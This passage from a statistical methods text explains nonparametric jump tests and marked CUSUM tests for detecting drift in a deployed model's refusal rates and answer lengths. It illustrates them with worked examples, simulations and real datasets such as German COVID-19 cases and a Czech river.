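When the output score is a refusal indicator, its variance necessarily depends on the refusal rate. The variance is 0.02 at a refusal rate of 2% and 0.24 at 40%, twelve times as large. An analyst who applied either test from the threshold literature to a deployed model would need a version that allows for unequal variance.

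### Comparing the right of a point with the left

A more serious limitation for this purpose is that both tests use a straight line as their null hypothesis, so a rejection means only that the relationship is not straight. If refusals rose slowly at first and then faster as prompts got longer, the tests would eventually trigger an alarm even if there were no threshold.

Cui and colleagues (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2023) replace the straight line with any smooth curve. Their model is X_i = μ(X_{i−1}) + noise. The null hypothesis is that μ has no jumps on the interval from l to u, and the alternative is that μ consists of smooth pieces with at least one jump between them.

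To test a single point x, the analyst estimates μ just to its right and just to its left. The right-hand estimate is a weighted average of the outcomes whose states lie between x and x + b:

μ_R(x) = Σ K((X_{k−1} − x)/b) X_k / Σ K((X_{k−1} − x)/b).

The *bandwidth* b sets how far from x the average reaches, and the *kernel* K is a function that sets the weight at each distance. The left-hand estimate, μ_L(x), uses the mirror image of K and covers states from x − b to x. The difference between the two estimates should be close to zero if μ is continuous at x, and it estimates the size of the jump if there is one. States with several dimensions have no single left and right, so the method does not carry over to them directly.

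A plain average on each side would not work well. The invented figures below illustrate the time-series method applied to prompts. They show a model's average answer length, in words, for prompts of slightly different lengths.

| Prompt length (thousand tokens) | 47 | 48 | 49 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, no jump | 470 | 480 | 490 | 510 | 520 | 530 |
| Answer length, jump of 30 words at 50 | 470 | 480 | 490 | 540 | 550 | 560 |

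In the first row, answers get 10 words longer for every extra thousand tokens. The plain average is 480 words to the left of 50 and 520 to the right, a difference of 40 words even though there is no jump. In the second row, the difference is 70 words, but the jump is 30.

The remedy is to let some weights be negative. With weights of 4/3, 1/3 and −2/3, from the nearest point to the farthest, the right-hand estimate in the second row is

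(4/3)·540 + (1/3)·550 − (2/3)·560 = 530,

and the left-hand estimate is

(4/3)·490 + (1/3)·480 − (2/3)·470 = 500.

Their difference is 30, the true jump. In the first row both estimates are 500, so the difference is zero. With these weights, each estimate extends the trend on its side to the point itself, and the difference between the estimates measures the jump there. Cui and colleagues get the same effect by requiring that ∫K(u)du = 1 and ∫uK(u)du = 0. For example, the kernel K(u) = 12u(1 − u)(3 − 5u) meets their conditions for the test. It is positive for states less than 0.6 bandwidths away and negative beyond that.

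The weighted difference is a noisier estimate than the plain one. Suppose each figure in the table is the average of 100 answers, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 100 words. The plain difference then has a standard error of about 8 words, and the weighted difference has one of about 22. In the first row, the plain difference of 40 words is almost five standard errors from zero, so it would almost certainly cause a false alarm. In the second row, the weighted difference of 30 words is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the analyst would need more data to confirm a jump that is real.

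### From one point to a whole interval

A difference of 30 words means more where there are many observations and little noise. The test statistic therefore scales it:

t_n(x) = (√f(x) / σ(x)) · [μ_R(x) − μ_L(x)],

where f(x) is the density of the state at x and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise there. Roughly n·b·f(x) observations fall within one bandwidth on each side, so multiplying t_n(x) by √(nb/(2λ)), with λ = ∫K(u)²du, converts it to standard errors. Because the formula uses the noise level at x itself, it allows for the unequal variability that changed Hansen's results.

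In practice, f and σ are unknown, so the analyst estimates f(x) from the number of observations near x, and σ²(x) from the squared residuals around a smooth fit to the data. The smooth fit blurs a real jump, which inflates the residuals near the jump and therefore the estimate of σ there. This may reduce the test's power where power matters most, although the effect disappears farther from the jump.

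An analyst who doesn't know where the jump is computes t_n(x) across the whole interval and takes the largest absolute value. As with Hansen's search, the threshold must allow for the number of places examined. For large n, Cui and colleagues prove that

P(√(nb/(2λ)) · max|t_n(x)| ≤ d_n + z/√(2 log(1/b̄))) → exp(−2e^(−z)),

where b̄ = b/(u − l) is the bandwidth as a fraction of the interval. The centring term is

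d_n = √(2 log(1/b̄)) + log(√K_2/(√2·π)) / √(2 log(1/b̄)), with K_2 = ∫K′(u)²du / λ.

The right-hand side is a form of the *Gumbel distribution*, which often describes the largest of many random values. For a 5% false-alarm rate, z is 3.66. With the kernel above and an interval ten bandwidths wide, the formula gives a threshold of roughly four standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single point chosen in advance.

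With this threshold, detecting the new jump in the refusal example, from 2% to 12% at 50,000 tokens, with 80% power would require roughly 1,600 prompts within one bandwidth on each side. An analyst who already knew the affected band needed only about 100 prompts from it in each period to compare refusal rates directly before and after the update. The jump test needs about 16 times as many per side because it searches the whole interval and its weights make each estimate noisier.

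The Gumbel formula is accurate only with very large samples, so Cui and colleagues simulate the threshold instead. They draw a sequence of independent standard normal numbers, treat each one as the state for the next, and compute the largest scaled difference with the same kernel and bandwidth as for the real data. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the largest difference when there is no jump, and its 95th percentile is the threshold for a 5% test. This works even though most real series look nothing like independent normal numbers, because after scaling, the limiting distribution does not depend on the shape of μ, the density of the state or the level of the noise. Hansen's search, by contrast, needs a distribution tailored to each dataset.

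Choosing the bandwidth b still takes judgement. A small b leaves few observations on each side, while a large one takes in so much of the curve that bends in μ distort the estimates. The theory requires b to shrink as n grows, more slowly than n^(−1/3) and faster than about n^(−1/9), which leaves a wide range at any given sample size. Cui and colleagues choose b by *cross-validation*, leaving out each observation in turn, predicting it from the others, and taking the bandwidth with the smallest total squared error. They choose the bandwidth for the variance estimate, h, in a similar way, and the theory requires it to be no larger than b. A bandwidth that predicts well is a reasonable default, but it may not be the best one for finding jumps.

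### What each assumption is for

The test assumes that the record is *stationary*, meaning that the same probabilities govern the series from beginning to end. This is a stricter form of the invariability that all state-domain smoothing relies on. A series can be stationary even if one of its regimes would be unstable by itself. Tong shows that a two-regime series that switches at zero, with slope α above and β below, is stationary if α, β and αβ are each less than 1. For example, β can be −5 if α is 0.5, because a negative value sends the series into the upper regime, where it tends to shrink back toward zero.

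Dependence on the past must also fade quickly. Cui and colleagues measure this dependence by how much the current value changes when one old random shock is replaced with a fresh one and all later shocks stay the same. The change must shrink geometrically with the age of the replaced shock. Their proof cuts the series into long blocks separated by short gaps. If dependence fades fast enough, the blocks behave as though they were independent, and normal approximations apply. A further condition rules out noise with extremely heavy tails, where a few outliers could dominate an average. The noise must also average zero given its own past, because a predictable error would bias the estimates on either side.

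The density of the state has to be positive throughout the interval and slightly beyond it, so that every x in the interval has data on both sides. In the Canadian lynx data, the threshold appears to lie near 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 1,000 animals trapped in a year, but few years had counts close to that. Tong concludes that the precise shape of the change there cannot be determined from the data. The condition also excludes states that take only a few values, such as the language of a prompt, because no other values lie immediately on either side of a given one. An analyst can compare these categories directly.

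Between jumps, μ must be smooth enough for its value near x to be a good guide to its value at x, and the theory requires three continuous derivatives. This condition separates a jump from a steep slope only as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. With real data, a continuous rise that takes place well within one bandwidth looks the same as a jump. For example, if a model's refusal rate climbed from 2% to 12% between 50,000 and 50,500 tokens, and the bandwidth was 5,000 tokens, the test would probably flag the rise. That error would matter little to an operator, but it is more serious that the test can miss regional drift that sets in gradually along the state, because such drift produces no jump.

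### Locating several jumps

Once the test has rejected the null hypothesis, the same curve shows where the jumps are. The analyst marks the x with the largest |t_n(x)| and removes every point within one bandwidth of it, because a single jump raises |t_n| at all nearby points. The analyst repeats this with the remaining points until no value exceeds the simulated threshold. The procedure therefore counts two jumps less than one bandwidth apart as one.

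Cui and colleagues prove that, for a test at level α, this procedure finds the right number of jumps with probability approaching 1 − α as n grows. When it does, the error in each location is of order √(b log n / n), provided the jumps do not shrink as n grows. Jumps that do shrink must stay well above √(log n/(nb)) to be distinguishable from noise. K. S. Chan proved in 1993 that when the data come from a threshold autoregression, the error of the standard least-squares estimate of the jump's location shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

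### Results on simulated series

Cui and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on simulated series of 500 and 800 observations, with 1,000 series in each of the eight settings without a jump. At a target of 5%, the shorter series gave rates of 3.6% to 6.5%, similar to the longer ones. At a target of 10%, the rates were 7.1% to 13.8% for 500 observations and 8.8% to 12.6% for 800. The highest rates came from the series with the strongest dependence between successive values. This fits the theory, which assumes that dependence fades as observations get further apart, and suggests some caution with long runs of closely related scores.

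They then compared their test with Tsay's on series of 800 observations from a threshold autoregression. The slope was always 0.5 for values below the threshold of 0.25 and varied for values above it. The table shows how often each test rejected its null hypothesis at the 5% level. The jump is given in standard deviations of the noise.

| Slope above the threshold | Size of jump | Cui and colleagues | Tsay |
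|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 25.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 40.6% | 83.1% |
| −0.1 | 1.00 | 64.6% | 90.4% |
| −0.3 | 1.33 | 79.2% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 1.67 | 91.0% | 100% |

The jump test did better only for the smallest change, and part of that advantage comes from its higher false-alarm rate. Tsay's test was clearly stronger for every larger change. It can use all 800 observations to estimate two lines, while the jump test relies on the observations within a bandwidth of each point. With a slope of −0.1, doubling the false-alarm target to 10% raised the rejection rate of Tsay's test only from 90.4% to 90.6%, which looks odd. The overall pattern does not depend on that row.

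The comparison's design also favours Tsay's test, because the true relationship consists of straight lines, as the test assumes. Cui and colleagues say that the parametric method is better "when the model is correctly specified". They did not compare the two tests on curved relationships, where Tsay's test would reject because of curvature alone and a high rejection rate would not be evidence of a jump. For a deployed model, where nobody knows how refusals or errors should vary with the input, the other test's weaker assumption is probably worth the loss of power.

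With a single jump of 1.6 standard deviations, the average error in the estimated location was 0.020 with 500 observations and 0.013 with 800. The procedure found the right number of jumps in about 94% of runs at either length. With two jumps 0.3 apart, the errors rose to about 0.05 and 0.04, and the success rate fell to 87% and 90%. Both jumps were at least three times the standard deviation of the noise, so smaller jumps that close together would be harder to separate. On another threshold autoregression, the jump test's average location error was 0.052 with 500 observations and 0.037 with 800. A method that assumed the correct two-line model had errors of 0.018 and 0.010.

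### Daily COVID-19 cases in Germany

Cui and colleagues' only example with real data uses daily counts of new COVID-19 cases in Germany over the 156 days from 28 April to 30 September 2020. They chose this period, between the first two waves, so that the series would be roughly stationary. The state is the logarithm of one day's case count, and the output is the change in that logarithm by the next day, which is approximately the daily growth rate. They test whether the growth rate jumps at some case count.

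The search covered 5.7 to 7.5 on the logarithmic scale, or about 300 to 1,800 daily cases, a range that contains 83% of the days. Cross-validation gave a bandwidth of 0.446. The statistic exceeded its simulated 1% threshold, and the procedure located jumps at 6.83 and 7.40, or about 922 and 1,630 daily cases. A smooth curve fitted without the jumps shows a quite different relationship between growth and the case count.

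Cui and colleagues connect both levels to government decisions. Cases first fell below 922 on 3 May, and two days later the government announced a gradual reopening of schools, restaurants and other places. Cases rose above 1,630 in August, when Germany introduced compulsory tests for travellers from high-risk countries. Cui and colleagues suggest that the lower level might signal when to reopen and the higher one might warn of a new outbreak.

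The evidence for this reading is thin. On average, only about 32 days fall within one bandwidth on each side of a point in the interval. Because the method requires negative weights, each one-sided estimate is at best as precise as a plain average of eight days. Weekend reporting delays also make growth partly predictable from the day of the week, whereas the theory assumes noise that averages zero given the past. One of the eight simulated settings had a seven-day pattern and produced no excess false alarms, but that pattern affected the size of the noise, not its average.

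The state is also confounded with the date. On most days from 16 to 30 September, the count was above 1,630, so the days above that jump come disproportionately from the end of the record. If people's behaviour or the testing rules changed between May and September, that could make growth at high counts differ from growth at lower ones. The test uses no dates, so it would report a jump whether the difference came from the count or from a change over time. Gao and Ling (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Structurally Changed Threshold Autoregressive Models*, separate the two effects by letting the threshold and the lines on either side of it change at an unknown date, but their method again assumes that each regime follows a straight line.

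## Tests for a change over time at particular states

A jump test ignores dates, so a jump in a model's current output may have been there since launch. The test can also find a jump in the record of a model that has never had one. Suppose an analyst pools scores from before and after an update. At state x, the pooled scores average

m_0(x) + w(x)·d(x),

where w(x) is the share of requests at x that arrived after the update. Even if the update shifted every score by the same amount, this average jumps wherever w does. For example, say an update raises refusals from 2% to 6% at every prompt length, and on the same day the operator starts accepting prompts of more than 50,000 tokens. If half of the shorter prompts in the record arrived before the update, the pooled refusal rate is 4% below 50,000 tokens and 6% above. With enough data, a jump test would flag 50,000 tokens, although refusals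 did not depend on length in either period.

A state that trends over time has a similar effect, because low values then come mainly from one period and high values from another. In the German COVID-19 series, this affects both the lower and the upper jump. In Cui and colleagues' timeline, daily cases eased after early May and began to rise again in late July. Counts below 922 therefore come largely from May, June and July, and higher counts from the first days of the record and from August and September. Anything else that made infections grow faster from August on, such as the return to school, could be mistaken for an effect of the count. Cui and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

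The same ambiguity arises in economics, where Koop and Potter (1998), in *Are Apparent Findings of Nonlinearity Due to Structural Instability in Economic Time Series?*, examined several macroeconomic series and concluded that apparent thresholds could be due to changes over time. Statisticians use "change point" for both thresholds and changes over time. Yang, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Change Point Detection for Nonparametric Regression under Strongly Mixing Process*, warn readers about this and call the search for discontinuities "fundamentally different" from their own problem, which is detecting a change in a regression curve at some date.

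### Subtracting the baseline

An analyst who has a baseline can turn the jump test into a test for drift. The drift test is derived here from Cui and colleagues' test. It is unpublished, and no simulations support it yet.

The analyst estimates m_0 from the baseline and computes a residual for each recent request:

e_i = Y_i − m̂_0(X_i).

If the estimate m̂_0 is accurate, the residuals at state x average d(x) inside the affected region R and zero outside it. The analyst then runs the jump test on the pairs (X_i, e_i). In the refusal example, an update raised refusals from 2% to 12% for prompts of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the residuals average 10 percentage points in that band and zero elsewhere. They jump up at 50,000 tokens and down at 100,000. The raw refusal rate after the update jumps up at both lengths, because the model already refused 40% of the longest prompts.

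For this to work, the baseline estimate has to reproduce any old jumps. An ordinary kernel estimate averages across them, so near 100,000 tokens it would climb gradually from 2% to 40% while the true rate leaps. The residuals would then jump by up to 38 points, even if nothing had changed. A simple remedy is to compute the difference between the right-hand and left-hand estimates in each period, with the same bandwidth, and subtract:

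D(x) = [μ_R(x) − μ_L(x)] in the recent data − [μ_R(x) − μ_L(x)] in the baseline.

An old jump contributes equally to both brackets, so it cancels, and the analyst doesn't need to know where it is. Most of the error from smoothing a curved m_0 also cancels.

The baseline's own noise still adds to the standard error of D(x). If the baseline contains n_0 requests and the recent data contain n, with the same mix of states, the standard error is √(1 + n/n_0) times what it would be with a perfectly known baseline. The increase is 5% when the baseline is ten times as large as the recent sample, and 41% when they are the same size. An analyst who ignored the 41% increase would in effect lower the threshold from four standard errors to 2.8. By the Gumbel formula for an interval ten bandwidths wide, this would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to almost 50%.

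Both periods also need enough requests on either side of every state tested. In the example with the newly accepted long prompts, there is no baseline above 50,000 tokens, and subtraction cannot make up for that. The recent window should lie entirely after the change. If only a share q of it does, the residuals average q·d(x) and the jumps shrink by the same factor. A change in the input mix is harmless as long as both periods still cover the same states, because it changes the number of residuals at x but not their average. Cui and colleagues prove their result for a series whose state is its own previous value. Applying it to prompts assumes that the noise in each score averages zero given all earlier requests, which may not hold in long conversations.

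A more basic objection is that an analyst who has residuals can simply test whether they average zero, and looking only for jumps discards that information. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the residuals are high everywhere but have no jump, so the test misses the change. Looking only for jumps is useful mainly when an unrelated cause shifts all scores together, such as the operator replacing the grading program. It also suits faults that come from an explicit rule, like the one-hour pause in Claude Code, because such rules produce abrupt jumps that the test can locate.

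### The marked CUSUM

*Consistent nonparametric change point detection combining CUSUM and marked empirical processes* (Mohr and Neumeyer, 2019) gives a test that uses n pairs of states and scores in time order. The null hypothesis is that m_t is the same function throughout, whatever its shape, and the alternative is that it changed once, at an unknown time. The test requires neither a jump nor a separate baseline.

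The analyst fits a single curve m̂ to the whole record, ignoring dates, and takes the residuals. For every date s, expressed as a fraction of the record, and every cut-off z in the state, the analyst then computes

T_n(s, z) = (1/√n) · Σ (Y_i − m̂(X_i)),

where the sum runs over the requests that arrived by date s and have a state of at most z. (Mohr and Neumeyer also leave out extreme states, where data are too thin to estimate the curve.) The test statistic is the largest absolute value of T_n over all dates and cut-offs. A second version squares T_n, averages it over dates and takes the largest value over cut-offs.

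Suppose the refusal record contains equal amounts of data from before and after the update. The fitted curve passes through 7% in the middle band, so residuals there average −5 points before the update and +5 afterwards. With z at 100,000 tokens, the sum sinks until the update and then climbs back to zero. With z at 50,000 it only fluctuates around zero, because nothing changed for shorter prompts. In general, if the change comes at s_0 and the input mix is stable, then for dates up to s_0

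T_n(s, z) ≈ −√n · s(1 − s_0) · ∫_{x≤z} d(x)f(x)dx.

The factor √n means that any fixed change eventually stands out from the noise.

If nothing has changed, T_n behaves in large samples like a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

Cov[T(s_1, z_1), T(s_2, z_2)] = (min(s_1, s_2) − s_1s_2) · Σ(min(z_1, z_2)),

where Σ(z) = ∫_{x≤z} σ²(x)f(x)dx. The first factor describes a path that starts at zero, wanders and returns to zero at the end of the record, as it must when the residuals come from a curve fitted to all the data. The second is the accumulated noise from states up to z. With a single state variable, dividing the statistic by the standard deviation of the residuals removes every unknown quantity, so one table of thresholds serves all datasets. This holds even if the noise is larger at some states than at others. With several state variables, the threshold depends on the data,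 and the proof requires smoother curves as their number grows.

Searching over cut-offs raises the 5% threshold only slightly, because sums with neighbouring cut-offs share most of their residuals. A CUSUM of the same residuals without cut-offs has a threshold of 1.36 standard deviations, and allowing every cut-off raises it to at most 1.48, by Paul Lévy's inequality for random sums.

The marked CUSUM is still subject to dilution because it compares every sum with the noise in all the traffic, including requests far from the affected region. By a rough calculation, it needs about 110,000 requests for 80% power in the refusal example, half of them from after the update. The CUSUM without cut-offs needs about the same number. Splitting prompts by length into 25 bands with equal traffic, and comparing refusal rates before and after the update in each band, would require only about 10,000 requests,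 even with a threshold corrected for 25 tests. This assumes that the date of the update is known and that one band happens to match the affected region. For small regions of roughly known width, this simpler comparison is probably better.

### A threshold from the data's own residuals

The table of thresholds assumes that the noise level at each state is constant over time. An update could violate this without changing the mean, for instance by making answer lengths more variable around the same average. Mohr and Neumeyer therefore offer a *wild bootstrap*. The analyst multiplies each residual by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, adds the product to the fitted curve, and treats the result as a new score for the same request. Refitting the curve and recomputing the statistic gives one simulated value. After a few hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of the simulated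 values is the 5% threshold.

Each artificial score keeps its date and its state, so a period with noisy output remains noisy. The random signs break up the runs of positive or negative residuals that drift in the mean would produce. If the mean does drift, the statistic from the real data keeps growing with n, while the simulated ones stabilise. Mohr and Neumeyer argue parts of this heuristically, because a full proof would need a limit theorem for non-stationary data that they did not find in the literature.

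Once the test has rejected its null hypothesis, the date of the largest |T_n| estimates when the change happened. According to Mohr and Selk (2019), in *Estimating change points in nonparametric time series regression models*, the error as a fraction of the record is of order 1/n, so the estimate is typically off by a number of requests that does not grow with the record. In their simulations with 100 observations, the estimate worked well for changes near the middle and poorly for changes near either end, where one of the periods had as few as 10 observations. Changes near the end were easier to date than changes equally close to the start. This helps an operator, who usually wants to find a recent change, but the test still needs a fair amount of data from after the update.

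### Shifts that cancel

The strongest reason to use cut-offs is that changes in different regions can offset each other. Without a cut-off, the expected value of T_n is proportional to

∫ d(x)f(x)dx

over all states, as Mohr and Neumeyer point out. This can be zero even though d is not. In the variant of the refusal example where a fall of 6.7 points among the longest prompts offsets the rise of 10 points in the middle band, no amount of data would help a CUSUM that pools all states. With z at 100,000 tokens, T_n includes the rise and excludes the fall. For the integral to vanish at every cut-off, d would have to be zero wherever there is traffic.

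Yang and colleagues give a more extreme case. The state is uniform between −1 and 1, the noise is normal, and the conditional mean of the score at state x switches from x to −x. High scores now come from the inputs that used to produce low ones, but the overall distribution of scores is unchanged, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can detect the switch.

Mohr and Neumeyer's first simulation had a similar symmetry. The conditional mean started as 0.5x, and halfway through the record it gained a term that was positive for positive x and equally negative for negative x. The marked tests detected the change more often as it grew, while the unmarked tests were not consistent, meaning that more data would not make detection certain. In a second simulation, each value depended on the previous one, with a slope that started at −0.9 and changed by various amounts. All the tests detected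 large changes, but the power of the marked tests rose much faster as the change grew.

A third simulation applied the bootstrap to series whose noise level also changed. The slope linking each value to the previous one went from 0.9 to −0.4 halfway through each series. The table shows how often the tests detected this change at the 5% level, in 500 simulated series per setting.

| Noise level changes after | Test | 100 observations | 300 observations | 500 observations |
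|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the record | Marked | 28.6% | 65.2% | 87.8% |
| | Unmarked | 19.2% | 24.8% | 26.4% |
| 50% of the record | Marked | 42.0% | 86.8% | 99.4% |
| | Unmarked | 31.6% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| 75% of the record | Marked | 40.4% | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| | Unmarked | 33.2% | 38.2% | 35.0% |

When only the noise level changed, the marked test gave false alarms in 3.0% to 6.8% of series, roughly consistent with a true rate of 5%. The unmarked test barely improved with more data, presumably because the shifts at positive and negative states nearly cancelled out. These results are encouraging for large changes, but a slope that falls from 0.9 to −0.4 affects almost every state, and none of the three simulations confines the change to a small share of the data.

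Mohr and Neumeyer also applied the test to the Ráztoka, a small Czech river. The state is the annual rainfall, the output score is the annual volume of water the river carried, and the record covers the 36 years from 1954 to 1989. As with a deployed model, the question is whether the same input still gives the same output. The test rejected stability with a p-value of 0.0006 and dated the change to 1979. Deforestation had started around then and is a plausible cause. The p-value comes from the large-sample distribution, and 36 points are far fewer than in any of the simulations, so its exact value is not very reliable.

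### Other ways to compare curves over time

The marked CUSUM modifies a test from *Testing Structural Change in Time-Series Nonparametric Regression Models* (Su and Xiao, 2008). The earlier test fits a single curve and accumulates the residuals, using weights that the analyst chooses for each state. Weights concentrated on the affected region would prevent the residuals from cancelling out, but the analyst would have to know the region first. With unsuitable weights, the test can miss a change however long the record is. The marked CUSUM in effect uses a family of weightings, each equal to 1 for states up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it.

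Hidalgo (1995), in *A Nonparametric Conditional Moment Test for Structural Stability*, had already proposed a test that assumes no formula for the curve. Hidalgo shows that the test is always consistent, and it allows for more than one change, provided the changes are fairly smooth.

Vogt (2015), in *Testing for Structural Change in Time-Varying Nonparametric Regression Models*, estimates a separate curve m̂(u, ·) around each date u and averages the squared differences between all pairs of dates:

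∫∫ (∫ [m̂(u, x) − m̂(v, x)]² π(x)dx) du dv,

where π sets the weight of each state. Squared differences can't cancel. Vogt's theory lets both the curve and the input mix drift gradually, but its main assumptions rule out sudden breaks. This fits an update that an operator releases to a few more users each day better than one that goes live everywhere at once. The disadvantage is that each estimate uses only requests close to both a date and a state. If the windows cover a tenth of the record and a tenth of the traffic, each estimate rests on about 1% of the data.

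For a sudden change, it is more efficient to fit one curve to everything before a candidate date and another to everything after it. Yang and colleagues do this at a fixed grid of states x_1, …, x_m and compute

W(t) = (t(n − t)/n²) · Σ_j [m̂_{before t}(x_j) − m̂_{after t}(x_j)]².

The date with the largest W is the estimated change point. The paper recommends the sum of squares for a change that is small but widespread, and the largest single difference for one that is "spiky and local". Drift in a small region is of the second type. The procedure raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold chosen so that errors vanish in very long records, so it has no stated false-alarm rate.

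In 2000, Delgado and Hidalgo proposed treating the date as another coordinate of the state and looking for discontinuities in any direction, which puts jumps and drift into one framework. Yang and colleagues object that such a method compares only data just before and just after each date, so it does not use the knowledge that the curve stays the same for the rest of each period.

### Four patterns of change

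The table compares three of the tests on four patterns of change, assuming a stable input mix. The pooled CUSUM uses raw scores from all inputs. The entries are derived here from the formulas above; nobody has run the three tests side by side on these cases.

| Change in the conditional mean | Pooled CUSUM | Residual jump test | Marked CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for all inputs | Detects | Misses | Detects |
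| Region with sharp edges | Detects slowly | Detects at the edges | Detects slowly |
| Region where the shift fades smoothly to zero | Detects slowly | Misses | Detects slowly |
| Opposite shifts in two sharp-edged regions | Misses if they cancel | Detects at the edges | Detects slowly |

If refusals rise by 10 points at every prompt length, so does the average, and the pooled CUSUM detects the change quickly. The marked CUSUM does too, because its sum is largest when the cut-off includes every prompt. The residual jump test cannot detect the change, because the residuals average 10 points on both sides of any length and the difference between right and left is zero.

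When the same rise affects only prompts of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the average moves by 0.4 points, and the pooled and marked CUSUMs both need on the order of 100,000 requests. The residuals jump by 10 points at each edge of this band, but the residual jump test is not necessarily faster. Even with a very large baseline, it needs roughly 1,600 recent prompts within one bandwidth of the edge on each side. If the band's prompts are spread evenly and the bandwidth is 10,000 tokens, only 0.8% of requests fall within one bandwidth above 50,000 tokens, so the test needs about 200,000 recent requests. The test has an advantage for smaller regions if the bandwidth shrinks with the region, because the number of requests it needs then grows as 1/p, compared with 1/p² for the other two tests.

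In the earlier fading example, the extra refusals peak at 20 points at 75,000 tokens and fall to zero at both ends of the band. The average rise in the band is still 10 points, so the two CUSUMs behave much as before. The residuals change by 8 points within a bandwidth of 10,000 tokens, but this change is a slope, which the jump test's negative weights are designed to remove, so the remaining difference is close to zero. A much steeper slope would look like a jump and might trigger an alarm.

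When the two shifts offset each other, the pooled average stays at 4.28%, so the pooled CUSUM has no signal to detect. The marked CUSUM needs about as many requests as it would without the fall, because its cut-off at 100,000 tokens excludes the requests where the fall occurs. The fall helps the residual jump test, because the residuals drop from +10 to −6.7 points at the boundary between the regions. The test would miss both shifts if they faded out smoothly.

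Of the three tests, only the marked CUSUM eventually detects all four changes. The residual jump test is better used to locate edges. Neither test replaces a direct comparison at states where the analyst already suspects a problem.

### When the mix of inputs changes too

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest a different approach in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a position paper on medical prediction models that excludes language models. They record each patient's features and whether the prediction was right, then test whether the joint distribution of the two is the same before and after deployment. Like the marked CUSUM, this can reveal a change in one group of patients even when overall accuracy is stable.

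However, the joint distribution also changes with the input mix. If very long prompts become more common, a joint test on prompt length and refusals will eventually reject, even if the refusal rate at every length has not changed. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that standard two-sample tests "cannot directly test conditional distributions". They regard binning and kernel methods, which could do so, as impractical when there are many features. Oda tries to get around this problem with a pair of classifiers, one with the outputs and one without.

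The marked CUSUM subtracts the fitted mean at each state before summing, so the residuals stay centred on zero when only the mix changes. However, the noise accumulates differently, so the table of thresholds no longer applies exactly. The model behind the wild bootstrap allows the mix to vary, with the same heuristic justification as before. Mohr and Selk's result on dating a change still holds if the mix shifts at the same moment as the curve.

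Yang and colleagues assume a constant mix because, they argue, a change in it makes detection easier. That is true if any change is of interest, but it does not help an operator who wants to know whether the model itself has changed. In econometrics, *Nonparametric Tests of Moment Condition Stability* (Juhl and Xiao, 2013) addresses the same concern. It tests whether a model's average errors stay at zero over time, using a statistic unaffected by changes in the data's distribution. It also cites a bootstrap by Hansen (2000) that allows the distribution of the inputs to change while testing whether a regression's parameters are constant.

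### From one record to a running monitor

Yang and colleagues describe their method as off-line, meaning that all the data are collected before the analysis starts. Mohr and Neumeyer's threshold likewise applies to a single test of a complete record. An operator who reran either method every night on the latest month of traffic would face the usual problem of repeated testing.

One way to adapt the idea, again derived here, is to estimate m_0 from a long baseline and run a separate CUSUM of residuals for each band of the state. Searching over bands adds only modestly to the detection delay, because a CUSUM's delay depends on the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If the operator accepts one false alarm per million requests, and the affected band is known and contains 4% of traffic, its CUSUM can give one false alarm per 40,000 of the band's own requests. With 25 such bands to monitor,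 each CUSUM can give only one per million of its band's requests, which raises the expected delay by about 30%, since ln(1,000,000)/ln(40,000) ≈ 1.3. The baseline has to be large because any error in m̂_0 adds a small constant to every residual in its band, and that constant can accumulate in the CUSUM and look like drift.

An operator may also want to know whether a threshold has moved. If a model used to refuse most prompts above 100,000 tokens and now does so above 80,000, a drift test would show a change between those lengths but not that a threshold had moved. Yau, Tang and Lee (2015), in *Estimation of Multiple-Regime Threshold Autoregressive Models With Structural Breaks*, divide a time series into periods and fit each one with a threshold autoregression that has its own thresholds. They choose the number of periods and thresholds by *minimum description length*, which allows an extra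 break or threshold only if it shortens the combined description of the model and the data. The number of possible combinations is huge, so they search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates found so far.

Gao and Ling study the simpler case of a single break in time. For every candidate date, they fit one two-regime model to the earlier data and another to the later data, then keep the date and the two thresholds with the smallest total squared error. They also derive how large the estimation errors tend to be, which gives confidence sets for the date and for each threshold. They say Yau and colleagues had shown only that the estimates approach the true values as the record grows. In tree-ring data from China, Gao and Ling found evidence of a possible change in climate between 1641 and 1663.

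Both methods assume that a series depends linearly on its own past values within each regime. To apply them to refusals, an analyst would have to replace the linear model with one for yes-or-no outcomes, and the past values with properties of the prompt. The published error bounds do not cover that version.

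## Limits when the state has many dimensions

The examples so far use a single number as the state, usually prompt length. A prompt also has a language, a topic and a format, and an update might affect only one combination of these properties, such as long legal questions in Polish. Software often represents a text as an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An analyst could in principle use the whole embedding as the state, but tests that average scores over nearby states would then have hardly any to average.

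### How local averaging runs out of data

Suppose a million inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension for each state variable. To estimate the conditional mean at a point, the analyst averages the scores in a smaller cube around it that covers a fifth of each variable's range.

| State variables | Inputs in a cube of side 0.2 | Side needed to hold 320 inputs |
|---|---|---|
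| 1 | 200,000 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.85 |

In the refusal example, a direct comparison needed about 100 prompts from the affected region in each period. With five state variables, a million inputs per period are enough if the region is a cube of side 0.2. With ten, the analyst would need almost a billion per period, or about 270 years of traffic at 10,000 requests a day. Using a wider cube dilutes the change again. With ten variables, only 0.03% of the inputs in a cube of side 0.45 come from a drifting region of side 0.2 inside it.

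An analyst who doesn't know which region is affected must also search for it. Dividing each of ten variables into fifths gives 9.8 million cells, but correcting the threshold for that many tests raises the number of prompts needed in the affected cell only about sixfold. The shortage of data is a much bigger problem. Because real prompts are not evenly spread, the shortage is less severe for common kinds of request and more severe for unusual ones.

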